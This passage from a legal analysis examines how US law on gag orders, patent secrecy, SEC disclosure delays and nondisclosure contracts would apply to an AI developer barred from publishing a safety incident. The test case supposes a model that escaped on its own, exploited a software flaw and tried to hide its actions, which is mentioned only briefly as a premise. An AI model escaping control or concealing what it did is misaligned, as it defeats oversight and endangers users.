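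The Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, rejected that rule in *John Doe, Inc. v. Mukasey* (2008). It held that judges must decide for themselves whether the government has a good reason for secrecy, and that the government must start the court case if the recipient objects. It suggested giving the recipient about ten days to object, the government 30 days to go to court and the judge 60 days to decide. Georgetown Law's *John Doe, Inc. v. Mukasey* (2008), a summary written on the day of the ruling, called the duty to start the case "novel". The government let the deadline for a Supreme Court appeal pass, according to NYCLU's *Obama Administration Will Not Ask Supreme Court To Take Up National Security*.

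After Merrill won the legal argument, the case went back to the trial judge, who heard the government's evidence without Merrill or his lawyers and still upheld the ban. Merrill received an unclassified, redacted summary of that evidence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Letters in Foreign Intelligence Investigations* (2009).

Congress wrote much of the Second Circuit's procedure into the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015. It removed the rule that made certifications conclusive, and it added the 30-day deadline and the statement of specific facts. A presidential review group had proposed that a judge approve each letter before the FBI sent it. Congress instead adjusted the review that takes place after a letter is sent, as the Congressional Research Service explains.

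The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states, reviewed the new law in a case about five letters. The FBI had sent them between 2011 and 2013 to CREDO Mobile, a phone company, and Cloudflare, an internet security company. The trial judge, Susan Illston, found good reason for secrecy about three of the letters. For the other two, both sent to CREDO in 2013, she ruled that the FBI's certification was insufficient. The government dropped its appeal of that ruling in November 2016, and CREDO could then reveal that it had received the two letters, according to EFF, which represented both companies.

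The companies appealed over the remaining letters and lost in the Ninth Circuit's *In re National Security Letter* (2017, amended 2022). The judges applied strict scrutiny but upheld the ban. They read the statute to require a reasonable likelihood of harm, not a mere possibility. They also noted that the FBI must consider each recipient individually, including the size of its customer base. News of a letter to a company with few customers is more likely to alert the suspect.

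### When harmless facts add up

In April 2014, Twitter sent the FBI a draft report it wanted to publish, which gave only the exact numbers of national security letters and surveillance orders it had received in the second half of 2013. The government allowed companies to report only broad ranges, and the FBI refused to clear the figures. Twitter sued in October 2014. Congress put similar ranges into law in 2015. Even the narrowest range starts at zero, so a company cannot reveal that it has received no letters.

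Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers at first found that the government had not justified the restriction, but she changed her mind after reading a more detailed secret explanation from the government. The Ninth Circuit agreed with her in *Twitter, Inc. v. Merrick Garland* (2023) that the restriction survived strict scrutiny. The FBI had argued that tracking exact totals over time would show spies and terrorists which services it was watching and which were safe to use. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024.

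Twitter argued that the FBI should judge Twitter's report in isolation. The Ninth Circuit ruled that the FBI could also consider what other companies would publish if Twitter won. An agency could use the same argument against an AI developer, conceding that one report of a model's escape is harmless but claiming that reports from several developers would show attackers which software the models find easiest to break into. The argument would be weaker than the FBI's because most of those reports would help attackers only if they identified the software, which developers could omit.

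### When a judge issues the order

In ordinary criminal investigations, a judge must find reason to believe that disclosure "will" cause a listed harm before issuing a secrecy order under section 2705(b) of the Stored Communications Act. "Will" is a stricter word than the "may" in the law on national security letters.

The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, upheld one-year orders of this kind in *In re Application of Subpoena 2018R00776* (2020). The unnamed company wanted to tell only the bankruptcy trustee of a business whose data prosecutors had demanded. The court applied strict scrutiny but rejected this narrower alternative because judges would have to decide whether each person a company proposed to tell could be trusted. A developer that asked to warn only a few other laboratories might meet the same objection, though it could answer that they need the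 warning to protect their own systems.

The D.C. Circuit (2023) upheld, under the First Amendment, a secrecy order attached to a search warrant for Donald Trump's Twitter account. Twitter had delayed handing over the data while it challenged the secrecy order, and finished three days after a court deadline. The trial judge fined it $350,000, and the appeals court upheld the fine too. X Corp. (2024), as Twitter had become, asked the Supreme Court to take the case, but the Court declined. A developer that receives a demand for its logs and a secrecy order should therefore hand over the logs on time, even while it contests the order.

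X had more success against an order covering accounts that nobody had yet identified. In December 2023, a magistrate judge in Washington approved a secrecy order that prosecutors could attach to any subpoena for user records in one investigation over the next year. The prosecutors would decide for each subpoena whether disclosure would cause harm. In January 2024, they attached the order to a subpoena for two X users' records.

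*In re Sealed Case* (D.C. Cir., 18 July 2025) held that the order did not comply with the Act because the magistrate had let the prosecutors decide whether disclosure would cause harm, a decision Congress had assigned to the court. Her own reasoning took up two lines. It did not address how circumstances might change within a year, for example if the investigation became public or the suspect was already in custody. It also did not address the possibility that a subpoena might concern someone who had played only a minor part in the crime.

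The D.C. Circuit's ruling did not prohibit all orders covering future subpoenas or decide whether this one violated the First Amendment. In *DC Circuit Limits Scope of Non-Disclosure Orders Under the Stored Communications Act*, the law firm Paul, Weiss suggested that some courts might now examine such orders more closely. The court's reasoning would help a developer if an agency asked a judge to forbid disclosure of any further incident involving the same model, because the judge would have to explain why disclosing incidents that had not yet happened would be dangerous.

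The public may have no way to check whether judges follow the ruling. Empower Oversight (2025), a group that supports whistleblowers, asked the same appeals court for access to the government's applications for particular secrecy orders. Law360's *DC Circ. Gag Order Rulings Reveal A Digital Privacy Paradox*, which discusses a later ruling, warns that the public may never learn whether courts followed the stricter process. No 2026 decision is known to have changed the test that judges apply to these orders.

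### The Freedman safeguards

Even if a company eventually wins, it has to stay silent while it waits. The Supreme Court addressed this problem in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors before showing it. Ronald Freedman showed a film without submitting it, and a state court convicted him. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the scheme lacked procedural safeguards. It required three:

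- Officials may restrain speech before a court reviews it only for a brief, specified period.
- The court must decide promptly.
- The officials, not the speaker, must go to court and prove that the restraint is justified.

The justices reasoned that a censor's job is to censor, so a board will be less sensitive to free speech than a court. They also thought a cinema owner might decide that one film wasn't worth a long lawsuit. Without the safeguards, the board's decision would often be final in practice.

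Appeals courts disagree about whether the government must provide these safeguards when it wants to keep an investigation secret. The Second Circuit held in Merrill's case that it must, although the judges accepted that a national security letter is not a typical prior restraint. The government had compared the letters with grand jury proceedings, which are secret by nature. The judges answered that secrecy might not be justified for a particular letter, so someone had to check whether it was.

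In 2017 the Ninth Circuit avoided deciding whether the Freedman safeguards were required by finding that the amended law provided all of them. It had to decide in Twitter's case, because the ranges for reporting totals did not come with the same procedure. The court held that the safeguards are unnecessary when a company wants to reveal information that the government gave it confidentially. It added that Twitter had received a fair process. The FBI had met the company to discuss the draft, Twitter had sued within four weeks of the refusal, and the government had carried the burden of proof in court.

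But the case took more than eight years, from October 2014 to March 2023, to settle what Twitter could publish about six months of 2013. The Ninth Circuit blamed the delay on the need to handle classified evidence and hoped that later cases would move faster. A ruling that came even one year later would be of little use to a developer trying to warn others about a flaw.

### Evidence that only the judge sees

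If the government asks, a judge reviewing a national security letter must examine the government's evidence *ex parte* and *in camera*, meaning without the other side and in private. The aim is reasonable, because the government should not have to reveal a secret to protect it, but the company cannot correct mistakes in evidence it is not allowed to read.

Twitter tried to gain access to the classified evidence by having its outside lawyer, Lee Rubin, obtain a security clearance. Rubin passed the background check, but the FBI still refused to show him the evidence, saying he had no "need to know" because helping a private company sue the government is not a government function. The Ninth Circuit upheld the refusal. It acknowledged that Twitter could not respond to what it did not know, but decided that the unclassified versions of the government's statements were enough. Yet the judges wrote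 that they had based their finding for the government mainly on the classified material.

Secret evidence would particularly handicap the developer in a dispute about software. Suppose the agency tells the judge privately that a hostile group is looking for the flaw in a widely used version of a program. The developer's engineers might know that this version does not contain the flaw, but they would never learn of the claim. The judge, who is unlikely to be a security engineer, might not notice the mistake. The developer also could not offer a narrower alternative, such as omitting one sentence, if it did not know which sentence worried the agency.

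Excluding the secret evidence would not necessarily help the developer. Judge Lawrence VanDyke, who agreed with the result in Twitter's case, would have ruled for the government on its unclassified statement alone, reasoning that courts owe the executive great deference on national security. A judge who shared his view could accept a general public warning without asking for details. Judge Gonzalez Rogers, by contrast, used her access to the secret evidence to demand a fuller explanation before accepting the restriction.

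The developer would also know more than Twitter did. Twitter's dispute was entirely about what the FBI knew about foreign spies, which Twitter could not see. An agency could hide what it knows about possible attackers, but the developer would have its own logs and could give the judge expert evidence on how the flaw works and how many users have fixed it. It could also ask for a redacted summary like the one Merrill received. In 2025, the D.C. Circuit left open whether a court may rely on secret evidence to uphold an order under the Stored Communications Act.

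### The test case under three levels of review

If Congress authorised secrecy orders about AI incidents and an agency ordered a developer to say nothing, the likely result of a court challenge would depend on which level of review Congress chose. The results below are inferences and leave aside the separate First Amendment arguments.

| What the developer wants to publish | Conclusive certification | Reason to believe | Fresh findings by the judge |
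|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit code before a fix exists | Agency wins | Agency wins | Agency probably wins |
| Exploit code after most users have installed the fix | Agency wins | Uncertain | Developer probably wins |
| The fact that the incident happened | Agency wins | Uncertain at first, then developer probably wins | Developer probably wins |
| A general account of what the model did | Agency wins | Developer probably wins | Developer wins |
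| Later incidents involving the same model | Agency wins if its certification mentions them | Uncertain | Developer probably wins |

Under the 2006 rule, a top official would certify that disclosure might endanger national security, and the judge would have to accept that unless the official had acted in bad faith. Proof that nearly everyone had fixed the flaw would not help the developer, since an official can be wrong in good faith. Even an email in which officials worried about bad publicity might not prove bad faith if they also believed the danger was real. A court would probably reject this kind of review for AI, as the Second Circuit did for national security letters.

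If the agency needed only a reason to believe that disclosure may cause harm, it would have to give the judge specific facts but would not have to show that harm was more likely than not. It could easily meet that standard for exploit code that still works. It might also persuade a cautious judge that the first news of the incident would prompt attackers to look for the flaw, though that argument would become much weaker once a fix was available. A vague certification could fail from the start, as the FBI's did for two of CREDO's letters.

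Requiring fresh findings would help the developer most, because the judge could uphold the order only after deciding personally that disclosing each piece of information it covers will cause harm. The agency's evidence about the exploit code would not justify silence about the victim's name or the model's attempt to hide its actions, so the judge would probably narrow the order. The agency could still win on the exploit code by showing that many users remained exposed.

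A court in California, where several leading AI developers are based, would probably apply strict scrutiny as well, whatever standard Congress chose. That would give the developer another chance to argue for a narrower order. But both Ninth Circuit cases show that the government can pass this test when judges accept its predictions about national security.

### Where the comparison fails

When the FBI sends a company a national security letter, it asks the company to keep secret the FBI's interest in one of its customers, which is information that came from the government. The developer in the test case would be keeping quiet about its own history, which it knew before any agency did.

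The Ninth Circuit ruled against Twitter without requiring the Freedman safeguards because Twitter was "restrained only in speaking about information it received from the government." The court contrasted Twitter with the reporter in *Butterworth v. Smith*, who had learned his facts on his own. A developer that discovered an incident itself could therefore cite the Twitter ruling to argue that it is entitled to the safeguards. If the agency also required the developer to submit each draft of its incident report for approval, the process would closely resemble review by Maryland's film board.

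Another reason the Ninth Circuit gave for treating national security letters leniently is that the recipient usually had no plan to speak about the subject before the FBI contacted it. An AI developer, however, may have promised its customers that it will publish serious incidents, and other laboratories may be waiting for its report. Silence would harm the developer and its readers much more than keeping quiet about one demand for billing records harms a phone company.

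The listed harms do not fit the test case well either. Secrecy about an investigation usually protects it from a suspect who might flee or destroy evidence. Here there may be no suspect, because the model acted without anyone telling it to. The agency would have to rely on a general danger to national security, which is the broadest of the four harms and the hardest for a judge to check.

A court would still have good reason to follow the national security letter cases for anything the developer learned from the agency. If officials told the developer in confidence that a foreign group was already using the flaw, they could probably stop the developer from repeating that warning. They could also ask for secrecy about the order itself. A judge who agreed to both restrictions could still let the developer publish its own account of the escape.

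## How long may a secrecy order last?

American law sets no general limit on how long a secrecy order may last, and no known court decision fixes a maximum period. Some orders end within weeks unless an official justifies them again, while others have lasted for decades because nobody had to reconsider them. But an order's length can decide whether it is lawful, because the government's reason for secrecy may disappear while the order stays in force.

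A month-long ban on publishing exploit code might survive strict scrutiny if users need the month to install a fix, but a five-year ban would restrict speech for most of that time without protecting anyone. Timing also mattered in *Butterworth v. Smith*, where the Court protected the reporter's speech only after the grand jury's term had ended.

An end date also affects who has to act once the danger has passed. If an order has one, the agency must justify any extension. Under an open-ended order, the company must hire lawyers and argue that the danger is over, although the agency may hold most of the evidence. A company with little to gain from speaking may stay quiet instead.

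The table compares five American arrangements. The last, a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule, lets a company postpone a legally required disclosure but does not order it to stay silent.

| Arrangement | First period | How it continues | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention Secrecy Act | Up to one year | One-year renewals, without limit | The agency must request renewal; the inventor must petition for earlier release |
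| National security letter | No fixed end date | Until the FBI or a court lifts the ban | The FBI must review the ban at two set points; the company can also go to court |
| Stored Communications Act order | Whatever the judge sets; federal prosecutors normally ask for a year or less | A new order from a judge | The prosecutor must apply again |
| Classification | Until a date or event the official chooses, otherwise usually ten years | Extensions up to 25 years, or longer for exempted records | The agency must extend it; others can request a review |
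| SEC disclosure delay | Up to 30 days | Another 30 days, then 60, then only by SEC order | The Attorney General must make a new written determination each time |

### The Invention Secrecy Act

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 resembles the test case in that it can silence private people about things they made without government money. When an inventor applies for a patent, Patent Office staff check the application against a list of sensitive technologies. The government keeps the current list secret. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor 2026), a law student's article on secrecy orders under the Act, reports that the 1971 list included solar generators and inflatable boats as well as chemical weapons.

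Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, if the government has no property interest in an invention, the Commissioner of Patents first decides whether publishing it might be "detrimental to the national security". If so, defence agencies can inspect the application, and the Commissioner must issue a secrecy order if one of them concludes that publication would be detrimental. If the government does have a property interest, the agency concerned needs to conclude only that publication might be detrimental.

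An official who classifies a document must be able to describe the expected damage, but the Act requires only the agency's opinion. The House Committee on Government Operations, in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), called the Act's standard "subjective and absolute".

The inventor may not then disclose the invention or any material information about it. Under the U.S. Code chapter *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*, a wilful disclosure can bring a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both. The Commissioner may also treat the invention as abandoned, in which case the inventor loses any claim against the government over it. The Patent Office notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) describes a milder type of order that mainly prevents unlawful exports and leaves the owner as free as possible to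 use the technical data.

An order lasts up to a year, and the agency can renew it for a year at a time by telling the Patent Office that the national interest still requires secrecy. No judge takes part, and the Act does not limit the number of renewals. In wartime, an order lasts until a year after the fighting ends. In a national emergency declared by the president, it lasts until six months after the emergency ends.

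The emergency clause once overrode the annual limit. President Truman declared an emergency in December 1950, during the Korean War, and it stayed in effect long after the war ended. The House Committee on Government Operations found that orders could therefore continue without review for 27 years, until March 1979. Presidents have declared many emergencies since then, yet the Patent Office still described yearly renewal as the normal rule in 2025. But the clause remains in the Act, and a president who declared an emergency over AI might try to use it.

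The committee also described a secrecy order that outlasted the reason for it. In November 1963 the Patent Office imposed secrecy on an application for radar-absorbing tiles that Conductron, a Michigan company, made for the F-111 military plane. The Air Force declassified the tiles in September 1970, partly because the field had advanced, but the order stayed in force until February 1975. Conductron had told the Air Force that the material had commercial uses and that it could not tell most engineers the material existed.

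Agencies still seldom let an order end. *Invention Secrecy Activity*, the Federation of American Scientists' table of Patent Office data, lists 6,471 orders in force at the end of fiscal year 2024. Agencies obtained 356 new orders that year and lifted 40. In fiscal year 2021 they lifted none. The figures do not prove that the renewals were wrong, because most orders cover inventions by the government or its contractors, some of which may stay sensitive for a long time. Private inventors received 76 new orders in the five years to 2024, though none in 2024. The online video *Your patent sucks* gives unofficial figures for fiscal year 2025 of 6,543 orders in force and 18 new ones on private inventors.

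No order on an AI invention is publicly known. The official figures could not reveal one, because they list the agency and the type of order but not the technology. The nearest known example is probably from 1978, when George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received an order covering a cipher device he had tried to patent. His university protested publicly, and the government lifted the order within about two months. A developer that could not mention its order could not start a similar protest.

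### Getting out of a patent order

An inventor can petition the Patent Office to lift a secrecy order and later appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. But the Patent Office forwards the petition to the defence agency that wanted the secrecy, so that agency decides first whether to end it. The Patent Office expects about five petitions for release a year, and another 20 asking to change an order or permit some disclosure. Nestor considers release unlikely, since the inventor may not know why an agency objected to the invention.

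Courts have rarely intervened. The House committee found that by 1980 no court had reviewed whether any secrecy order was appropriate. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) thought orders on private inventors might be vulnerable as prior restraints but knew of no First Amendment challenge to one. Nestor adds that the government may lift an order before a court hears the case, leaving the inventor without standing, the legal right to bring it. The article proposes letting inventors keep standing after the order ends.

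The Act offers compensation for secrecy, unlike the other arrangements in the table. Once the Patent Office finds that an invention would otherwise qualify for a patent, its owner can claim for the damage caused by the order and for any government use of the invention. If the owner and the agency cannot agree on a full settlement, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers just, and the owner can sue for the rest.

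Few inventors have received much compensation. The Defense Department received 29 claims between 1945 and 1980, about one for every thousand orders requested, and the committee called the right to compensation "more illusory than real". The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* lists a later suit by two inventors, Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, against the Air Force, which ended in 2015 with a payment of $63,000. A similar right would do little for an AI developer, because a safety warning has no obvious market value, and paying the developer would not help the people who never received the warning.

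An inventor can avoid much of this by publishing first, since American law generally allows a patent application up to a year after publication. Nestor argues that such exceptions have made the Act less effective. A developer that wants to patent a defence it built after the incident could publish its safety report before filing, so that any later order would come too late to keep the report secret.

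### Evidence from the Second World War

During the Second World War the Patent Office imposed secrecy on about 11,200 applications, roughly one in 25, with no expiry dates. Economists have been able to study long secrecy orders because the office issued so many and then lifted most of the remaining ones on a single day, 30 November 1945. An invention made secret in 1941 might have stayed hidden for four years, and one made secret in 1945 for only a few months.

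In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) used this abrupt end to study how secrecy affected companies and later inventions. He identified 8,475 secret patent applications, about three-quarters of the total, from the records of three wartime agencies. His wider data covered nearly 2.5 million patents granted between 1920 and 1979. He excluded patents from the atomic bomb project, which the mass release did not cover.

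Companies that received many orders moved their patenting away from the affected technologies, and the change lasted until at least 1960. Some temporarily stopped patenting altogether. The effect was particularly strong for companies outside the wartime research effort, and weaker for large ones. Later patents were also less likely to cite these outside companies' inventions if the inventions had been secret for long periods. Gross attributed this to follow-on inventions never being made. Evidence from the chemical company Du Pont suggested that secrecy delayed the sale of new products.

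ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019) cites an earlier version of the study, which found that secret patents filed in 1945 received 15% more citations than those filed in 1940. This is consistent with longer secrecy doing more damage, but it could also reflect other differences between inventions from the two years.

The orders also seem to have done what the government wanted. New technical terms from the titles of secret patents rarely appeared in other patents or in the wider literature until after the war. This is good evidence that the orders limited public knowledge, but it doesn't show what foreign spies learned. The study concerns inventions with commercial value, so its findings on patenting are of little use for judging the harm of suppressing a safety warning.

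The wartime procedures bear more directly on how an AI order should end. Any one of four agencies could have an order imposed, but all four had to agree to lift it. Getting that agreement could take two to six months, and officials tended to "play it safe" and leave the order in place. One agency's records list releases for only 311 of 4,837 orders. The War Production Board, by contrast, reviewed all 1,700 applications it had recommended for secrecy in 1944, and nearly all of those orders had ended by September 1945. The end of the war probably explains part of the difference, but reviewing every order also meant that inventors did not have to request a review.

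### The SEC's limits on delay

The SEC's timetable for cyber incidents is much shorter. Under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, a company that reports to the SEC must tell investors about a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The company can delay if the Attorney General determines in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

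The first delay can last up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can allow another 30 after a new written determination. In extraordinary circumstances, a risk to national security can justify a final 60 days. After those 120 days, the company needs an order from the SEC to delay any further.

In its guidelines, the Department of Justice (2023) distinguished the danger of an incident from the danger of disclosing it. It expected that companies could usually describe an incident in general terms without creating a substantial risk. The Attorney General can delay disclosure if, for example, an attack used a flaw that has no fix or other reasonable protection and disclosure could lead to more attacks. The Attorney General can also delay just part of a disclosure, for instance by letting the company say when an incident happened but not what kind it was. The department can end a delay early if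 the risk disappears.

These limits have gaps. The department alone decides whether to approve a delay, and its guidelines give companies no enforceable rights. Mondaq explains that a separate rule barring companies from disclosing classified information takes precedence over the cyber disclosure rules. Classified details could therefore stay secret after the 120 days. However, an agency cannot use the delay to silence an unwilling company, because the guidelines require the company's agreement when the agency proposes the delay.

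No official count of approved delays is known, but at least two companies have disclosed that they received one. AT&T learned in April 2024 that hackers had copied call and text records for nearly all its mobile customers. The Justice Department approved delays in May and June, and the company disclosed the theft on 12 July. F5, which makes networking software, discovered in August 2025 that state-backed hackers had copied some of its source code and information about flaws it was still fixing. The department approved a delay in September. F5 disclosed the attack and released software updates on 15 October, about two months after the discovery.

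### Time limits on investigative secrecy

Secrecy about investigations used to be open-ended more often than it is now. Nicholas Merrill, who challenged a national security letter as "John Doe", could not identify himself as its recipient until 2010, four years after the FBI withdrew its demand. He could not reveal everything the FBI had asked for until 2015, eleven years after he received the letter.

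The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 required the Attorney General to adopt procedures for reviewing these bans at appropriate intervals. The FBI now reviews a ban three years after it opens a full investigation, and again when the investigation closes. It must lift the ban unless one of the harms in the statute still justifies secrecy. If the FBI keeps the ban after the closing review, it has no further review scheduled. If it sends a letter in the fourth year of an investigation, it reviews that letter's ban only at closing.

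In 2019 the New York Times used records that EFF had obtained to report on about 750 letters whose secrecy the FBI had lifted. The FBI had issued roughly half a million letters since 2001. These numbers suggest that most recipients over those years never received permission to speak, but they do not give a release rate, because the new procedures did not cover investigations that had closed before they took effect.

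The Stored Communications Act lets a judge impose secrecy for as long as the judge considers appropriate. Microsoft sued the Justice Department in 2016, complaining that it had received 2,576 secrecy orders in 18 months and that 1,752 of them had no end date. A federal judge allowed its First Amendment claim to proceed. In October 2017 the department told prosecutors to ask for a year or less unless circumstances were exceptional. Microsoft then dropped the case, so the court never decided whether open-ended orders were constitutional. The one-year limit is department policy, so a later administration can change it, and it does not bind state prosecutors.

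The NDO (nondisclosure order) Fairness Act would put shorter limits into the statute. In most cases an order could last no more than a few months unless a judge renewed it, and the judge would have to explain in writing why the secrecy was narrowly tailored. The House passed versions in 2022 and 2023, but the Senate passed neither. No version is known to have become law.

### After the flaw is fixed

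Suppose the agency in the test case forbids the developer from publishing exploit code for the technical flaw. The software's maker releases a fix after 20 days, and most users have installed it after 60. If Congress had copied the patent system, the order could continue for the rest of the year, and the agency could then renew it without going to a judge. The developer would have to ask the same agency to end the order sooner.

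The FBI's review schedule would help even less, because both reviews depend on an investigation, and there may not be one if the model acted on its own. Under a one-year court order, the developer would have to stay silent for about ten months after most users had protected themselves, unless it persuaded the judge to change the order. Under limits like the SEC's, the agency would have to justify continued secrecy after 30 days and again after 60. It would have a reasonable argument the first time, while many users were still exposed, but a much weaker one the second.

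The reason for secrecy could begin to weaken even sooner, once a fix is public, because skilled attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what the maker repaired. Hiding the exploit code then gives users less protection, though publishing it would still save attackers some work. A court could reasonably allow a short period for users to install the fix but refuse to wait until every user had updated.

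The agency could instead propose that the order end when a fix is available. That would match the reason for secrecy more closely than a fixed date would, but some makers never release a fix, perhaps because they have gone out of business. The order would then be open-ended unless it also had a final date. The same problem arises with a model that anyone can download, because its dangerous behaviour may never be completely fixed. An agency might have good reason to seek a longer ban on disclosing the exact prompts that trigger such behaviour, but it should still have to justify the ban again at fixed intervals.

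The other layers of the test case need their own time limits, because the reasons for hiding the incident or the order itself may end while the exploit code is still dangerous. If one long order covered every layer, the developer could argue that secrecy for each layer should have ended when the reason for it did.

Short orders can be harder to challenge in court, because a 30-day ban may expire before a judge rules on it. American courts can still hear such a case if the dispute is too brief to litigate and the same party is likely to face it again. A developer that had received several consecutive orders would have a good argument that this exception applies. An agency could object that frequent renewals take too much work, a concern the House committee raised in 1980, when officials had to review some 3,500 patent orders a year. That objection would be weaker for AI incidents if an agency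 sought secrecy only in a few serious cases.

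## What if the secrecy comes by contract or by request?

An agency may be able to keep an AI developer quiet without issuing an order. It can offer the developer a contract with a nondisclosure clause, or an official can ask the developer to hold off on disclosure. These routes may matter more in practice than formal orders, because a developer that has agreed to stay quiet rarely challenges the arrangement in court.

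Courts enforce some promises of secrecy even when the agency could not have ordered the same secrecy. They also forbid officials from using threats to silence anyone, but the silenced party must prove that a threat occurred.

### The nondisclosure terms in the federal framework

Section 3(b) of Executive Order 14409 lets developers give the government early access to their most capable models, subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use ...". The order does not specify who must keep what secret.

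These requirements are most naturally read as binding the government, which would be holding a company's unreleased model. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* read them as protections for participating developers. But the same words could also cover a clause that stops a developer from revealing what government testers found. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* noted in June that the specific confidentiality terms did not yet exist, and the government has not published the finished framework.

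Constantin reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft, so they at least had a chance to object to such a clause. Smaller companies and developers of open models were largely absent when the White House previewed the framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). They may have to accept terms that their largest competitors helped to shape.

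According to Mondaq, taking part might also become close to compulsory in practice, because a company that stayed out would risk its reputation and invite national security scrutiny. A developer that felt forced to join could not sue to enforce the order's promise of a voluntary framework, because section 5(c) rules out any enforceable right against the government. The developer would have to base any claim on a statute or the Constitution.

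### The case for confidential sharing

The government can reply that confidentiality lets companies share dangerous findings early. The developer in the test case could report the flaw the day it found it, and agencies could protect their own networks while the software's maker prepared a fix. Without a promise of confidentiality, the developer's lawyers might tell it to wait, in case a leak or a FOIA request exposed the report to an attacker or a competitor. The Congressional Research Service expects participating companies to benefit from working more closely with defence and civilian agencies on security. It also warns that officials may ask more probing questions about a model's design and training, and that a federal store of sensitive model details could attract hackers.

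This is a good argument for secrecy on the government's side, and the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 already works this way. If a company voluntarily tells the Department of Homeland Security about weaknesses in vital systems and asks for protection, the submission is exempt from FOIA, and an official who knowingly leaks it can go to prison for up to a year. The company can still publish its own information.

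The argument is much weaker for a clause that stops a developer from publishing its own findings. Such a clause could even reduce early sharing, because a developer that planned to warn the public would have a reason not to involve the agency.

### When a promise of secrecy is binding

The main cases on promises of secrecy to the government involve former intelligence officers. Victor Marchetti signed a secrecy agreement when he joined the CIA. After he resigned, he planned a non-fiction book about the agency, and the government sued to make him submit it for review. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the government. The judges considered the agreement a reasonable condition of a job that gave him access to secrets. But they refused to enforce it for unclassified information, or for classified information that the government had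 officially disclosed. They also expected the CIA to respond within 30 days of receiving a manuscript.

Frank Snepp, who had served with the CIA in Saigon, published a book in 1977 about the fall of South Vietnam without first submitting it to the agency for review. For the purposes of the case, the government accepted that the book contained no classified information. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court nonetheless ruled 6–3 that he had broken his agreement and must hand over his profits. The Court added in a footnote that the CIA could have imposed reasonable restrictions on him even without an express agreement.

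In *Edgar v. Haines* (2021), five former public servants challenged the review systems of the CIA, the Defense Department and two other intelligence bodies over vague standards and long delays. The Fourth Circuit followed *Snepp*, asked only whether the systems were reasonable, and upheld them. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022.

An agency would cite these cases to enforce a nondisclosure clause against an AI developer, but they cover only part of what a developer knows. Marchetti and Snepp learned their secrets because the government employed them and trusted them with the information. In 2019 a trial judge applied the same rule to Edward Snowden, who had signed secrecy agreements as a CIA employee and as an NSA contractor. A developer's engineer who signs a nondisclosure agreement to attend a classified briefing is in a similar position with respect to that briefing. But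 the developer in the test case learned of the escape from its own logs.

For the developer's own findings, the agency would have to rely more on the developer's promise to keep them secret. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court let a source seek damages from two newspapers that had promised to keep his name secret and then printed it. The newspapers had accepted the restriction themselves, and the law on enforcing promises applied to everyone.

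Courts are more suspicious when the government pays for silence. Ashley Overbey settled a police-abuse claim against the city of Baltimore for $63,000 and agreed not to discuss it. After she replied to hostile comments online, the city kept half the money. In *Overbey v. Mayor of Baltimore* (2019), the Fourth Circuit refused to enforce the clause because the public's interest in hearing her outweighed the city's reasons for silencing her. A developer could make the same argument if an agency tried to enforce a promise to hide a dangerous model behaviour. The agency would have a stronger reason than Baltimore if it only wanted secrecy until users could install a fix.

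### Conditions the government may not attach

The government generally does not have to offer a company a contract or early advice. But under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, it may not use such a benefit to make someone give up a constitutional right.

The most useful case for a developer is *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress had required groups that received US funding for HIV/AIDS work abroad to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement 6–2, holding that the government may set conditions that define what its programme pays for, but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside the programme.

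A clause covering the government's own test results during the 30-day review would probably fall inside the programme. A clause barring the developer from ever describing an incident involving the same model would go well beyond it, especially if the incident happened before the review began. Applying the case to the framework is an inference, because a company that joins may receive only access and goodwill, not money, although the doctrine also covers benefits other than money.

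Companies that already work for the government have some protection as well. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a trash hauler in Kansas said that his county had ended his contract because he criticised its commissioners. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from such retaliation, although judges must weigh the speech against the government's interests as a customer.

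### What a contractor's staff may still report

Federal rules also limit the secrecy a contractor can impose on its own staff. Since 2015 Congress has barred agencies from using appropriated funds for contracts with companies whose confidentiality agreements stop employees from lawfully reporting waste, fraud or abuse to federal investigators. The standard contract clause is FAR 52.203-19, part of the government's purchasing rules, and it does not affect separate agreements that protect classified information.

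The clause would help an engineer who discovered that the developer had billed the Defense Department for safety tests it never ran, but it would not clearly help a colleague who wanted to warn people that the model had escaped, because an accident doesn't necessarily involve waste, fraud or abuse.

Another law, 41 USC 4712, is closer to her situation. It bars a contractor from punishing an employee for reporting "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" related to a federal contract. An employer cannot make her sign this protection away. But the law covers only reports to listed recipients, such as a member of Congress or an inspector general, and not statements to the press. It also excludes disclosures about work for intelligence agencies. That exclusion could matter a good deal here, because the NSA is an intelligence agency and decides which models the framework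 covers.

Neither rule gives the company itself a right to publish. A framework agreement that involves no federal money might fall outside both.

### When a request becomes a threat

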